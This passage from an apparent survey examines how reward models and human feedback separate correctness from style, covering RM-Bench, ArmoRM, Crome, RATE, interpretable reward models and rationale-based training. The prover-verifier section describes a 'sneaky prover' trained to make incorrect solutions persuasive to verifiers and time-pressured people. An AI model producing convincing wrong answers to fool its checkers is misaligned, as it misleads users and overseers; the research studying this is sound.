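Crowdworkers judged more than half of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical to be good. The figure was 54.4% in conversations with few or no offensive messages, so hostile users don't explain it. The crowdworkers may have overlooked false statements, which weren't on the researchers' list of reasons for calling a message bad. Or a message may have confused one user but made sense to other people. The combined option makes it impossible to tell these explanations apart.

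A menu can also let raters pick which part of the system failed. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, studied chatbots that write a search query, pick out useful search results and compose a reply. Crowdworkers talked to the chatbots and said after each reply whether they were satisfied. If they weren't, they described the problem in their own words. They also chose whether the chatbot most needed a better search query, better use of the results or some other improvement, and then supplied the better query, the relevant result or a better reply.

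The researchers trained chatbots on different parts of this feedback, and new conversations with crowdworkers gave these results for one of them, SeeKeR:

| Feedback used in training | Good replies | Poor search query | Poor use of results | Other problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Written comments | 51.3% | 11.6% | 12.7% | 12.3% |
| Satisfied or not | 55.5% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.7% |
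| Faulty step, with corrections | 56.7% | 8.6% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Last two combined | 59.1% | 7.8% | 10.2% | 11.6% |

Feedback on the faulty step reduced bad search queries most. But the workers also supplied better queries, so the experiment can't show how much naming the step would achieve without a correction. A plain verdict of "satisfied" or "not satisfied" did almost as well overall. Its row shows the better of two methods for using the verdicts. The other method reached 53.7%, so the choice of method mattered about as much as the choice between these two kinds of feedback.

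A faulty step also differs from a fault that the reader sees. The false pasta answer might come from a bad search query or a misread search result. An engineer would want to know which, but would still not know whether the reader objected to the falsehood. Xu and colleagues also note that their workers were paid, and warn that asking for this much detail might put real users off.

### When more detail makes the reward model worse

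Research on image generators suggests that more detailed feedback is not always better. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,000 AI-generated images that people had rated for how satisfying they were. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted separate qualities, such as whether the image was distorted, photorealistic or true to the prompt, and combined these predictions in a weighted sum. The direct model predicted people's ratings better.

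Collins and colleagues then asked people to compare images that the two kinds of model had picked. People preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time. Neither model had an advantage in this comparison, although the direct model had one earlier.

One possible reason is that the list left out qualities that mattered to people. To test this, the researchers replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that depended only on whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model that learned those three qualities now beat the direct model. Adding five irrelevant qualities made little difference, but a model that learned only the irrelevant ones did far worse.

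This kind of reward model can account only for the qualities on its list. If users dislike condescension and the list covers only truth, relevance and completeness, the model cannot represent condescension. An ordinary reward model could at least learn to give condescending answers low scores. The three rewards that Wu and colleagues combined have the same limitation.

The image study doesn't show that detailed feedback from people would fail, because another AI model supplied the labels for the separate qualities. Some of those labels may have been wrong, and a weighted sum may be too simple to capture how people combine qualities. However, the study does show that detailed feedback can take much longer to give. In the later comparisons, people took an average of 53 seconds to choose the better image overall, while the times for eight separate qualities added up to 186 seconds.

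### Marking faults in newer models' answers

More recent work has closed some of the gaps in the labels. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, gave raters a list of reasons for disliking a piece of text, including separate entries for factual error, confusing writing and unsuitable tone. Raters could tick several reasons and mark overlapping pieces of text, so they could record that a sentence was both false and confusing. They took 455 seconds on average to mark two answers and choose between them, only 9% longer than to choose without marking.

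Using this feedback, the team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that produced the answers, rewrite the disliked pieces one at a time. They paired each new version with the one before it, marking the new one as preferred. When raters compared the trained models, the one trained on these revisions had an Elo rating of 1634, and the one trained on ordinary comparisons had 1465. That gap means the first model should win about 73% of the time, although the margin of error is wide (4 to 247 points). The revisions provided more training pairs, but this wasn't the main cause of the gap, since a version trained on about a fifth of them reached 1620.

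These results are encouraging for training but are weaker evidence about causes. The rewriting model always received the marked text together with the reasons, so the improvement could have come mostly from knowing where the problem was. Raters also ticked an average of 3.8 reasons for each piece of text they marked, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. Agreement between raters on the exact text and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that raters didn't have to list every fault, so one person's omission isn't a disagreement. That is fair, but it also means an unticked box for confusing writing is weak evidence that the writing was clear. The team didn't test the method on frontier models.

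Professional editors do better, but mainly on facts. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three copy-editors marked faults in news articles and short answers, mostly written by AI. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the text one editor highlighted overlapped with another's highlights. Their agreement about which faults a text contained varied much more, even after several rounds of guided discussion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it was 0.75 for factual errors, 0.51 for incoherence and 0.24 for tone. The order was the same on a stricter measure, but the scores were only 0.18, 0.11 and 0.01.

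So the editors often agreed that something was wrong with a passage but not on what it was. The categories may partly explain this. Shaib and colleagues counted needlessly complex words as a fault of tone and poor organisation as incoherence, so the jargon answer about pasta would have counted as a tone fault. The editors also decided whether they disliked a text overall before they marked its faults, so their overall opinion may have influenced their marking through a halo effect.

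The faults that best predicted a bad overall verdict depended on the kind of text. They were factual errors and poor structure for short answers to questions, and they included irrelevance, incoherence and tone for news articles. A developer who learned how much each fault matters from one kind of text could therefore misjudge the other.

Developers would like AI models to mark the faults instead, since people are slow and expensive. When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5, released in 2025, to find one type of fault at a time, it usually agreed with the editors about whether an article contained that fault. But it found only 3% of the text they had highlighted, and only 16% of the text it highlighted matched theirs. *FINEST* (2026), a study of answers on sensitive topics, reports that reviewers found 80.2% of a model's feedback acceptable, but they counted feedback as acceptable even if it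 named faults that weren't there. The model reported too many logical errors, often by flagging apparent problems that a later part of the answer resolved.

Correctly labeling a fault doesn't guarantee a correct repair either. In *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), small language models revised their solutions to physics problems after feedback on a particular type of error. Feedback on calculations reduced calculation errors in three of the four models. Feedback on misreading the problem helped one version of Llama 3.2 but led a larger version to misread problems more often. The paper suggests that feedback can introduce new errors when it misses the source of the failure.

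Separate rewards for different qualities are still in use, but automatic checks now often replace the human marks. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a language model score factual accuracy and information density separately. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses three rewards, much like Wu and colleagues. A program counts the claims in an answer, T, and the number that are true, F, and the reward combines

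- F / (T + 1), for accuracy
- log(1 + F), for detail
- 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer, and 0 if not

with adjustable weights on the last two. As in the earlier experiment, padding can raise the accuracy score without removing a falsehood. The comparison with the reference answer is meant to discourage padding by checking relevance and general quality. It is also the only part of the reward that could penalise jargon or condescension, and it reduces everything the judge dislikes to a single 0.

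## Can a reward model score correctness apart from style?

A model can score correctness largely apart from style if it is told to judge only correctness. A good language model then picks the right answer about equally often whether the wrong one is plain or elaborate. Most reward models learn from overall preferences instead, and in 2024 one of the best did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was longer or better formatted than the right one. Developers have since trained models to predict several qualities at once, or to respond to one quality and ignore others. They have also looked inside reward models for the features that drive a score. Reward models now make fewer of these errors, but a score labeled "correctness" can still reward other things.

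### Crossing correctness with style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies correctness and style separately across about 1,300 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, the researchers tricked it into inserting factual errors, and people checked both versions. For maths and programming, GPT-4o tried each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct answer and one incorrect one. For safety, the correct answer refuses a harmful request or responds to a harmless one that sounds dangerous.

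Every answer comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. The correct answer is more elaborate than the incorrect one in "easy" comparisons and less elaborate in "hard" ones. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds.

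Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models and found that many did not ignore style. One model gave 4.48 points to a true sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a false version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, then among the strongest reward models, was right in 70.1% of all comparisons but only 46.6% of the hard ones.

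Much newer results appear in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative. The team had Qwen3-235B, a large language model, rate answers from 1 to 5 under four rubrics (written scoring instructions), one at a time. They also tried a newer and much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, with the helpfulness rubric. These are the percentages of RM-Bench comparisons in which the correct answer got the higher rating:

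| Model and rubric | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, helpfulness | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruction following | 87.8 | 81.7 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, honesty | 85.5 | 82.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, truthfulness | 82.2 | 82.3 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, helpfulness | 85.4 | 83.7 | 80.9 |

When both answers had the same style, Qwen3-235B did about equally well under all four rubrics, so it seems to have been equally able to spot the errors. The rubrics differed in how much style affected its judgments. Its accuracy fell by about 21 points from the easy to the hard comparisons under the helpfulness rubric, but by 2 under the truthfulness rubric. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell by less than 5 points even under the helpfulness rubric.

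Some of the 21-point fall may be reasonable. In the general questions, the short answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones at least 350, so the detailed ones contain far more information, and a helpfulness score should reflect that. RM-Bench has no versions that are rude or full of jargon. The jargon answer about pasta is short and has no formatting, so its style would count as plain in RM-Bench. The results are good evidence that a model can judge truth apart from length and formatting, but they don't show whether it can judge truth apart from clarity.

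### Several scores from one model

Running a large model once for every quality is expensive, whereas a reward model can produce several aspect scores in a single pass. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a well-known example, ArmoRM. It predicts 19 kinds of rating, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and learned them from eight datasets. The score for quality k is

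s_k = w_k · f

where f is the list of numbers that the network has computed by the end of the answer, and w_k is a list of weights for that quality. Training chooses the weights that make the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings as small as possible.

The team trained only these weights and left the rest of the network, taken from an ordinary reward model trained on overall preferences, unchanged. All 19 scores are therefore different weighted sums of the same numbers. If those numbers contain little information about truth beyond what makes an answer generally appealing, no choice of weights can supply more.

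To compare answers, ArmoRM combines its scores into one:

R = g₁(s₁ − λ₁v) + g₂(s₂ − λ₂v) + …

The g's are non-negative weights, one for each quality, that add up to 1. A small additional network, the gate, sets them based on the prompt, so that safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. The gate is trained on pairwise preferences. The other term, v, is the verbosity score. Most of the other scores rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted λv from each, choosing λ so that no correlation with verbosity remained in the UltraFeedback dataset. However, a longer answer can deserve a higher score for being more complete, and the subtraction removes that credit too.

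ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, while the ordinary reward model it started from scored 83.6. ArmoRM nearly matched a model with more than 40 times as many parameters. But RewardBench tests the combined score, so these results don't show that each part of the score measures what its name suggests.

The gate also takes only the prompt as input, so a novice and a physicist who type the same question about pasta get the same weights, although jargon is a fault only in an answer to the novice. The breakdown can show how ArmoRM computed a low score for the jargon answer, but not why this user disliked it.

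#### Different names for the same thing

Aspect scores reflect any correlation between the ratings they are trained on. Suppose people's ratings of correctness and clarity correlate at 0.8, near the top of the range estimated earlier for correctness and coherence in HelpSteer. A "clarity" score that was just a rescaled correctness score would then explain 64% of the variation in the clarity ratings, which would look respectable on ordinary test data. But if an answer was one standard deviation better than average in correctness and two worse in clarity, as the jargon answer might be for a novice, the score would put its clarity 0.8 standard deviations above average.

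The Apertus team measured this overlap for their four rubrics, using ratings by Qwen3-235B of answers from 30 models to 60,829 prompts. Some overlap is unavoidable, because hard prompts and weak models lower every score at once. To remove these effects, the team adjusted each rating:

adjusted rating = rating − average for that prompt − average for that model + overall average

The correlations between the four qualities ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 before this adjustment and still ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 after it. The wording of the rubrics may partly explain the remaining correlation, since the helpfulness rubric gives its two lowest marks to answers with errors. Clarity has no rubric of its own and is only one of several considerations under helpfulness.

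The team concluded that one score could safely replace all four. They chose helpfulness, partly because truthfulness had the weakest correlation with the rest. That makes sense for measuring general quality, but someone diagnosing faults would want a score that doesn't follow the others. Truthfulness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.64 after the adjustment, yet the two rubrics gave very different results on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Two rubrics can therefore correlate highly on ordinary answers and still differ in ways that matter on unusual ones.

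*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent design, in which one network produces both aspect scores and an overall score. The team trained the whole network on aspect ratings and pairwise preferences at once. In one version with 7 billion parameters, the average of the aspect scores ranked the better answer higher in 64.4% of RM-Bench comparisons, up from 52.0% with training on aspect ratings alone.

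The method probably didn't make the aspects more distinct. The team assume that the aspect ratings, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference, and prove from this that a high overall score guarantees a minimum for the *average* of the aspect scores. A false answer could reach that minimum by being very coherent. Averaging the aspect scores on RM-Bench has the same problem, because it doesn't test whether the correctness score alone tracks correctness.

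### Training on answers that differ in one quality

If overlapping data cause the problem, developers can create answers in which the qualities come apart. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method they call Crome. It starts from ordinary preference data and adds artificial pairs in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that should matter for a good answer, such as factuality and relevance.
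2. It rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as the preferred one.
3. The researchers place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.
4. They keep the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

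In the pasta case, step 2 might change "a lower temperature" to "a higher temperature" in a correct explanation. Both versions would have the same length and tone, so the reward model could only tell them apart by their content. Step 3 might put the same two explanations under a question about why tyres lose pressure in cold weather. Neither would answer that question, so any remaining preference between them would have to come from something other than how well they answered it.

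For a tie, the loss depends on d, the difference between the two scores:

tie loss = −½[log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

The loss on a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the two answers have equal scores, and it rises to 1.13 when either answer is 2 points ahead. Training on ties therefore pushes the scores together, while training on the other pairs pushes them apart.

Crome doesn't require researchers to list the irrelevant features that a reward model might exploit. With Gemma-2-9B as the base language model and a reward model that reads both answers together, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Crome beat RRM by 12 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. It also did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of rewording and clutter in reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model keeps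 its preferences when such changes don't alter the meaning.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM on difficult conversations in six settings, using three base models and two types of reward model, and Crome did worse in three of them. The tie pairs do seem to help, since every version of Crome that included some kind of tie beat the version without any.

Crome defines a good answer relative to the question. When the true and false pasta explanations are paired under the tyre question, the tie label trains the reward model to treat the false one as no worse. This suits a model that has to choose the best answer to a question, but the model learns whether an answer is correct *for that question*, which is close to HelpSteer's definition of correctness, and not whether its statements are true.

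Crome's reward model also produces a single score. If clarity is one of the qualities that should affect the score, training makes the score fall for both falsehoods and unclear writing. The researchers know which quality they changed in each artificial pair, but a new answer's score doesn't show which quality lowered it.

### Measuring one quality's effect by rewriting twice

Rewriting answers can also show how strongly an existing reward model responds to a quality. Asking a language model to change only that quality in an answer is better than comparing the average scores of answers with and without it, because those two groups may differ in other ways. However, language models tend to tidy up other things as they rewrite.

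Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting every text twice. Suppose the quality is a cheerful tone. GPT-4o rewrites a cheerful text to be gloomy, then rewrites the gloomy version to be cheerful again. The researchers ignore the original and compare the two rewrites:

effect = average of [r(cheerful again) − r(gloomy)]

Texts that start out gloomy go through the rewrites in reverse order. If GPT-4o corrects spelling whenever it rewrites, both rewrites have correct spelling, so the corrections cancel out.

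To test the method, the team chose a quality that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6, so a single rewrite would suggest that the initial vowel had lowered the score by 2 points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the team added more typos, while the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites moved away from it.

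For several leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length and complexity than simple averages did. Some reported biases towards long answers may therefore reflect something correlated with length rather than length itself.

The correction is guaranteed to work under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the quality under study. Correcting typos probably satisfies the first assumption, but rewriting for clarity may not. A language model that simplifies a technical explanation may drop a qualification or a step, and one that makes a simple explanation more technical may invent details. One rewrite removes content and the other adds it, so the changes wouldn't cancel. Srivastava and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried using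 paraphrases as ties, and warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content as well as the style.

### A second rating for the jargon answer

A company could apply the same idea to a person. The jargon answer makes two claims, that lower pressure lowers the boiling point ("saturation temperature") and that this slows the softening of the starch ("gelatinisation"). A plain version with the same claims would be "The air pressure is lower up there, so water boils at a lower temperature, and the starch in the pasta softens more slowly." Adding "so give it a few extra minutes" might please the user, but the extra advice would spoil the comparison.

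If a user gives the first version a thumbs-down and the plain version a thumbs-up, the most obvious explanation is the vocabulary, though the user might also have liked any second attempt or understood more on a second reading. Following the logic of double rewriting, the company could randomly show users either the plain version or a reworded version that keeps the jargon.

Suppose that of the novices who disliked the original, 60% like the plain version and 15% like the reworded jargon. Plain words then raise approval by 45 percentage points on average. By Dawid and Musio's formula, the chance that a typical novice who liked the plain version would have rejected the reworded jargon is between 75% and 100%. The lower bound is 1 − 15/60.

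The rewrite also has to preserve false claims. When the chatbot blamed the slow cooking on an "elevated saturation temperature", a faithful plain version would have said that water boils hotter in the mountains, and the user might have been happy with it. Their approval would suggest that they had objected to the wording, but it wouldn't make the answer true. Someone would still have to check the physics, and compare the claims in the two versions to make sure that only the wording had changed.

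### Looking inside the reward model

Researchers can look inside a reward model as it processes an answer, instead of changing the answer. The model represents the text as thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert these numbers into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text, and then rebuild the original numbers from that list. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to respond to something recognisable.

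Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put such features at the centre of a reward model called SARM. They kept the first half of a language model, added a sparse autoencoder that they had already trained, and computed the score directly from its features:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Here z is how active a feature is, and w is its weight, which SARM learns from ordinary pairwise preferences. In the largest version, the autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 possible features, of which at most 192 are active at a time. Anyone can list the active features and see exactly how many points each one added to or subtracted from the score.

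This transparency didn't make SARM worse overall. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, while GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. But on the part about facts, SARM scored 68.5 and GPT-4.1 scored 82.9.

The features come without names, so Zhang and colleagues collected passages that activated each one and asked GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. Some of its descriptions fit poorly. It connected one feature with privacy and ethics, but one of that feature's example passages only invites the user to ask more questions. It described another as consistently derogatory, offensive or illegal, but its examples include a mild joke about people complaining in a bar.

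A feature's label can also fit the passages without identifying a fault. For example, one feature responds to calculations and programming and raises the score, which may reflect a preference for technical answers whether or not their calculations are right. The features the paper highlights concern subject matter, ethics and harm, not factual errors or unclear writing.

To show that the features could be controlled, the team increased the weight of one that was often active in safe responses. Scores for safe responses rose, which follows from the formula because a larger w must increase an active feature's contribution. Other scores hardly changed, which is more informative because it suggests that the feature is fairly specific to safe responses.

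#### From a feature to a cause

Suppose GPT-4o labelled a SARM feature "wrong", and the feature took half a point off an answer. Setting it to zero would raise the score by half a point, which would show that the feature lowered the score but not that the falsehood activated it. The feature might instead respond to hesitation, if false answers in the data often sound hesitant.

Most reward models have further layers between a feature and the score, which makes even the feature's own effect uncertain. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two ways of measuring how much each part of a reward model matters. Attribution divides the final score into each part's contribution. Patching replaces a part's activity on one answer with its activity on another, then reruns the rest of the model to see how the score changes. Only patching tests what happens when a part behaves differently.

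Nadaf ranked 64 parts of each model by attribution and by patching, and the two rankings disagreed. Their average correlation was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one Skywork example, a part of the last layer had the largest attribution, at 5.6 points, but patching it barely changed the score. Patching the corresponding part of the first layer changed the score by 30 points, although its attribution was unremarkable. Nadaf suggests that other parts can compensate for a change late in the network, but later layers can't make up for a disruption at the start.

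This small test used one pair of answers for each of three qualities, and it examined whole parts of the network rather than features from a sparse autoencoder. It is a good reason for caution about attribution, but it doesn't measure how often a feature's label would mislead someone.

Nadaf also found that different qualities overlap inside both models. The tool represents each of four qualities as a direction in the model's space of internal numbers. Every pair of directions had a positive cosine, from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in the Skywork model. Identical directions have a cosine of 1, while unrelated directions in a space this large usually have a cosine close to 0. Some of the overlap may reflect that good answers tend to be good in several ways, but the overlap makes it harder to find a direction that stands for correctness alone.

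Researchers could better test a feature labelled "wrong" by making controlled changes to the text. They could give the model the true and false sentences about Schrödinger's cat, which differ by one word, and then versions of both that are hesitant, long or full of jargon. A feature that detects falsehood should respond to the changed word in every version, but not to the changes in style.

### When the right answer is known

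In school mathematics, a program can check the final answer against a key, which leaves people free to judge only how easy the solution is to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used this to train for legibility, by which they mean reasoning that is clear and easy to check. Their method is a game with three roles:

- A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
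- A larger model, the helpful prover, earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A sneaky prover earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The provers and the verifier train in turns. The sneaky prover keeps finding ways to make wrong solutions persuasive, and the verifier gradually learns to reject them. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that even a weak verifier can confirm after this training.

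The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The improvement suggests that solutions legible to a small model are also somewhat legible to people. The decline matches Wen and colleagues' finding that training can make wrong answers more convincing.

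A rejection is easier to interpret here than a thumbs-down on an ordinary answer because the key shows whether the final answer is correct. If someone rejects a solution whose final answer is right, they may have been unable to follow the reasoning, or they may have spotted a mistaken step that happened to lead to the right number. The key can't rule out a mistaken step because it covers only the final answer.

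*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model Kirchner and colleagues trained for legibility solved about 60% of the problems, while one trained only to be correct solved 80%. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it, and must keep the same final answer.

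In Kim and Lee's experiment with small, older models, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A single model trained on both goals in their version of the original game got only 22.3% right. They acknowledge that this comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separating the goals, because the single model had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

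The translator automatically changes a solution's presentation and keeps its content, as the plain version of the jargon answer must do. Kim and Lee saw the solutions become shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to follow. They also checked only that the final answer stayed the same, which it did 99.8% of the time. A translator could pass this check if it kept the conclusion that pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains but replaced the correct reason with a false one.

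## How much does a written reason add?

If a user gives a thumbs-down and writes "What is saturation temperature?", the company learns from one comment what the rewriting experiments in the last section would need dozens of users to establish. Researchers call a written reason for a rating or preference a rationale. In experiments so far, rationales have added less than one might hope. A reward model that Nvidia trained to write out raters' reasons did worse than one trained on their verdicts alone. In the cleanest test of feedback on errors, a strong model repaired only about 3 percentage points more answers when told what the problem was than when told only that the answer was wrong. That test covered only mistakes of content, most of which the model could find by itself. A reason may help more when the fault depends on the reader, but people can also be mistaken about their own reasons.

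### What raters write when they justify a choice

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published comparisons that raters had made alongside the HelpSteer2 scores. At least three people usually compared each pair of responses, said how strongly they preferred one, and explained why in about 100 words on average. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people, but asked for explanations of only 10 to 50 words.

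To find out what the raters cared about, both teams counted the justifications that contained certain keywords, such as "accurate" or "wrong" for correctness. The 2024 team also had a language model read each justification and say which qualities it discussed. These are the percentages that mention each quality:

| Quality | HelpSteer3, keywords | HelpSteer2, keywords (2025 count) | HelpSteer2, keywords (2024 count) | HelpSteer2, language model |
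|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4 | 67.7 | 12.9 | 61.4 |
| Coherence | 49.5 | 66.5 | 3.5 | 30.3 |
| Verbosity | 31.2 | 46.5 | 4.0 | 23.6 |
| Complexity | 9.2 | 17.1 | 0.6 | 8.0 |

HelpSteer3 justifications are less than half as long (215 characters on average, compared with 483), so they have less room for any keyword. Within HelpSteer3, justifications for responses in languages other than English are the shortest and also mention correctness least. The first two columns therefore don't show that HelpSteer3 raters cared less about correctness.

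The two keyword counts for HelpSteer2 are harder to reconcile. They use the same list of words, yet one finds correctness in 12.9% of justifications and the other in 67.7%. The gap can't be explained by the 2024 count covering only one justification per pair, because those justifications are about as long as the rest. The later count is more believable for correctness because it is close to the language model's figure. For coherence, the later count is more than twice the language model's figure, perhaps because the keywords include "list", "format" and "direct", which can appear in many kinds of comments.

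The word lists also mix wrongness with unclarity. "Understand" counts as a correctness word and "difficult" as a complexity word. If a rater called the jargon answer about pasta "difficult to understand", the complaint would count toward correctness and complexity but not coherence. Anyone who wants to separate the two faults would have to read the raters' sentences.

The guidelines also shaped what raters wrote. The HelpSteer2 guidelines told them to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, which is partly why they mention correctness so often. HelpSteer3 raters had to avoid phrases such as "I think that", so their justifications read more like rulings than personal reactions. The newer guidelines tell raters to penalise a highly technical answer, usually under coherence, if an average adult would struggle with it and a more accessible answer was possible.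 But the user who gave the thumbs-down may find technical answers easier or harder than an average adult would.

### Training on the justifications

Wang and colleagues tested whether training on the HelpSteer2 justifications improves a reward model. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to read a prompt and two responses, write a rater's justification, and then name the better response. This model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same model trained to name the better response without a justification scored 90.0. The team's best reward model, which learned from the raters' scores and the strength of their preferences, reached 94.1.

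The team suggests that a model may learn why one response is better more effectively by working it out than by copying people's explanations. However, the model trained on justifications did slightly better than the one trained on bare verdicts (82.2 against 80.0) on the test's difficult general conversations, which were the tasks most like the training data. It lost the overall lead because of its score on reasoning, meaning maths and programming, which was 84.9 against 90.9. Reasons for preferring one travel itinerary to another may not help with a proof. The dataset was also small, at about 6,600 comparisons.

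Using several people's reasons for the same comparison seems to help. When the team used one justification per pair instead of up to three, the score on difficult conversations dropped from 82.2 to 71.7. One person's explanation may be a poor guide to what made a response better, even for a model given thousands of such explanations.

The HelpSteer3 reward models learned from scores and preferences, not from the text of the justifications. Some of them do write explanations, however. These generative reward models, a newer type, write a critique of each response before scoring it. Leaving out a penalty for badly formatted output, the reward for a critique of two responses is

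reward = −|s₁ − h₁| − |s₂ − h₂| − |p − q|

where s₁ and s₂ are the model's helpfulness scores for the two responses, h₁ and h₂ are the human scores, p is the model's preference and q is the human one. The critique affects the reward only through the numbers that follow it. If raters marked down an answer because it was false, a critique that blames jargon can still earn full reward, provided the scores come out right.

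The best generative model got 84.2% of RM-Bench comparisons right, while the team's best ordinary reward model got 82.4%. The generative model started from a different language model that had already been trained in reasoning, so the critiques may not account for the whole gain. Still, the gain shows that writing a critique can make the verdict more accurate, but not that the critique gives the raters' reasons.

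### Reasons that a model supplies

Better results come from Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, who used rationales to train the language model that writes the answers. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairwise preferences without a separate reward model. DPO looks at how much training has changed the probability of each answer. If A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one, it computes

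m = β · [log(P(A) / P₀(A)) − log(P(B) / P₀(B))]

where P is the probability the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before, and β is an adjustable setting. The usual loss is −log sigmoid(m), which falls as the model shifts towards A and away from B. Just and colleagues added a term for the rationale:

loss = −log sigmoid(m) − γ · log P(rationale)

Here P(rationale) is the probability the model gives to the written reason after seeing the question, both answers and which one won. The setting γ determines how much the reason counts.

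Suppose users prefer a plain, true explanation of the pasta problem to both the jargon answer and the false answer. The ordinary loss treats these two preferences the same way. With the added term, the model must also learn that "it uses words a beginner may not know" explains the first preference and "it gets the boiling point backwards" explains the second. The two comparisons therefore train the model differently, which they could not do with a bare rating alone.

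The experiments mostly used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with those of a version that had no preference training. On one dataset, Orca, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 examples to win 60% of these comparisons, while DPO with rationales needed about 3,000 and eventually won over 66%. When GPT-4o compared the two methods directly, DPO with rationales won more than 60% of the time on each of two datasets.

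But no rater wrote any of these rationales. Just and colleagues told a language model, usually the one they were about to train, which answer was preferred and prompted it to explain why. In UltraFeedback, the other dataset, GPT-4 had also supplied the ratings behind the preferences. The rationales were therefore one model's explanations of another model's judgments. Training on them can teach a model useful habits, but they aren't evidence of why any person disliked an answer.

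The content of the rationales mattered. When the team shuffled them so that each one described the wrong pair of answers, the model trained on them lost 99% of comparisons with the one trained on the originals. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed lost 87%. Training on good rationales also made answers much shorter, less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary DPO on the Orca data. The team links shorter answers to rationales that praise conciseness. Accuracy on a test of factual questions rose by only one or two percentage points, so a large part of GPT-4o's preference may have been for how the answers were written.

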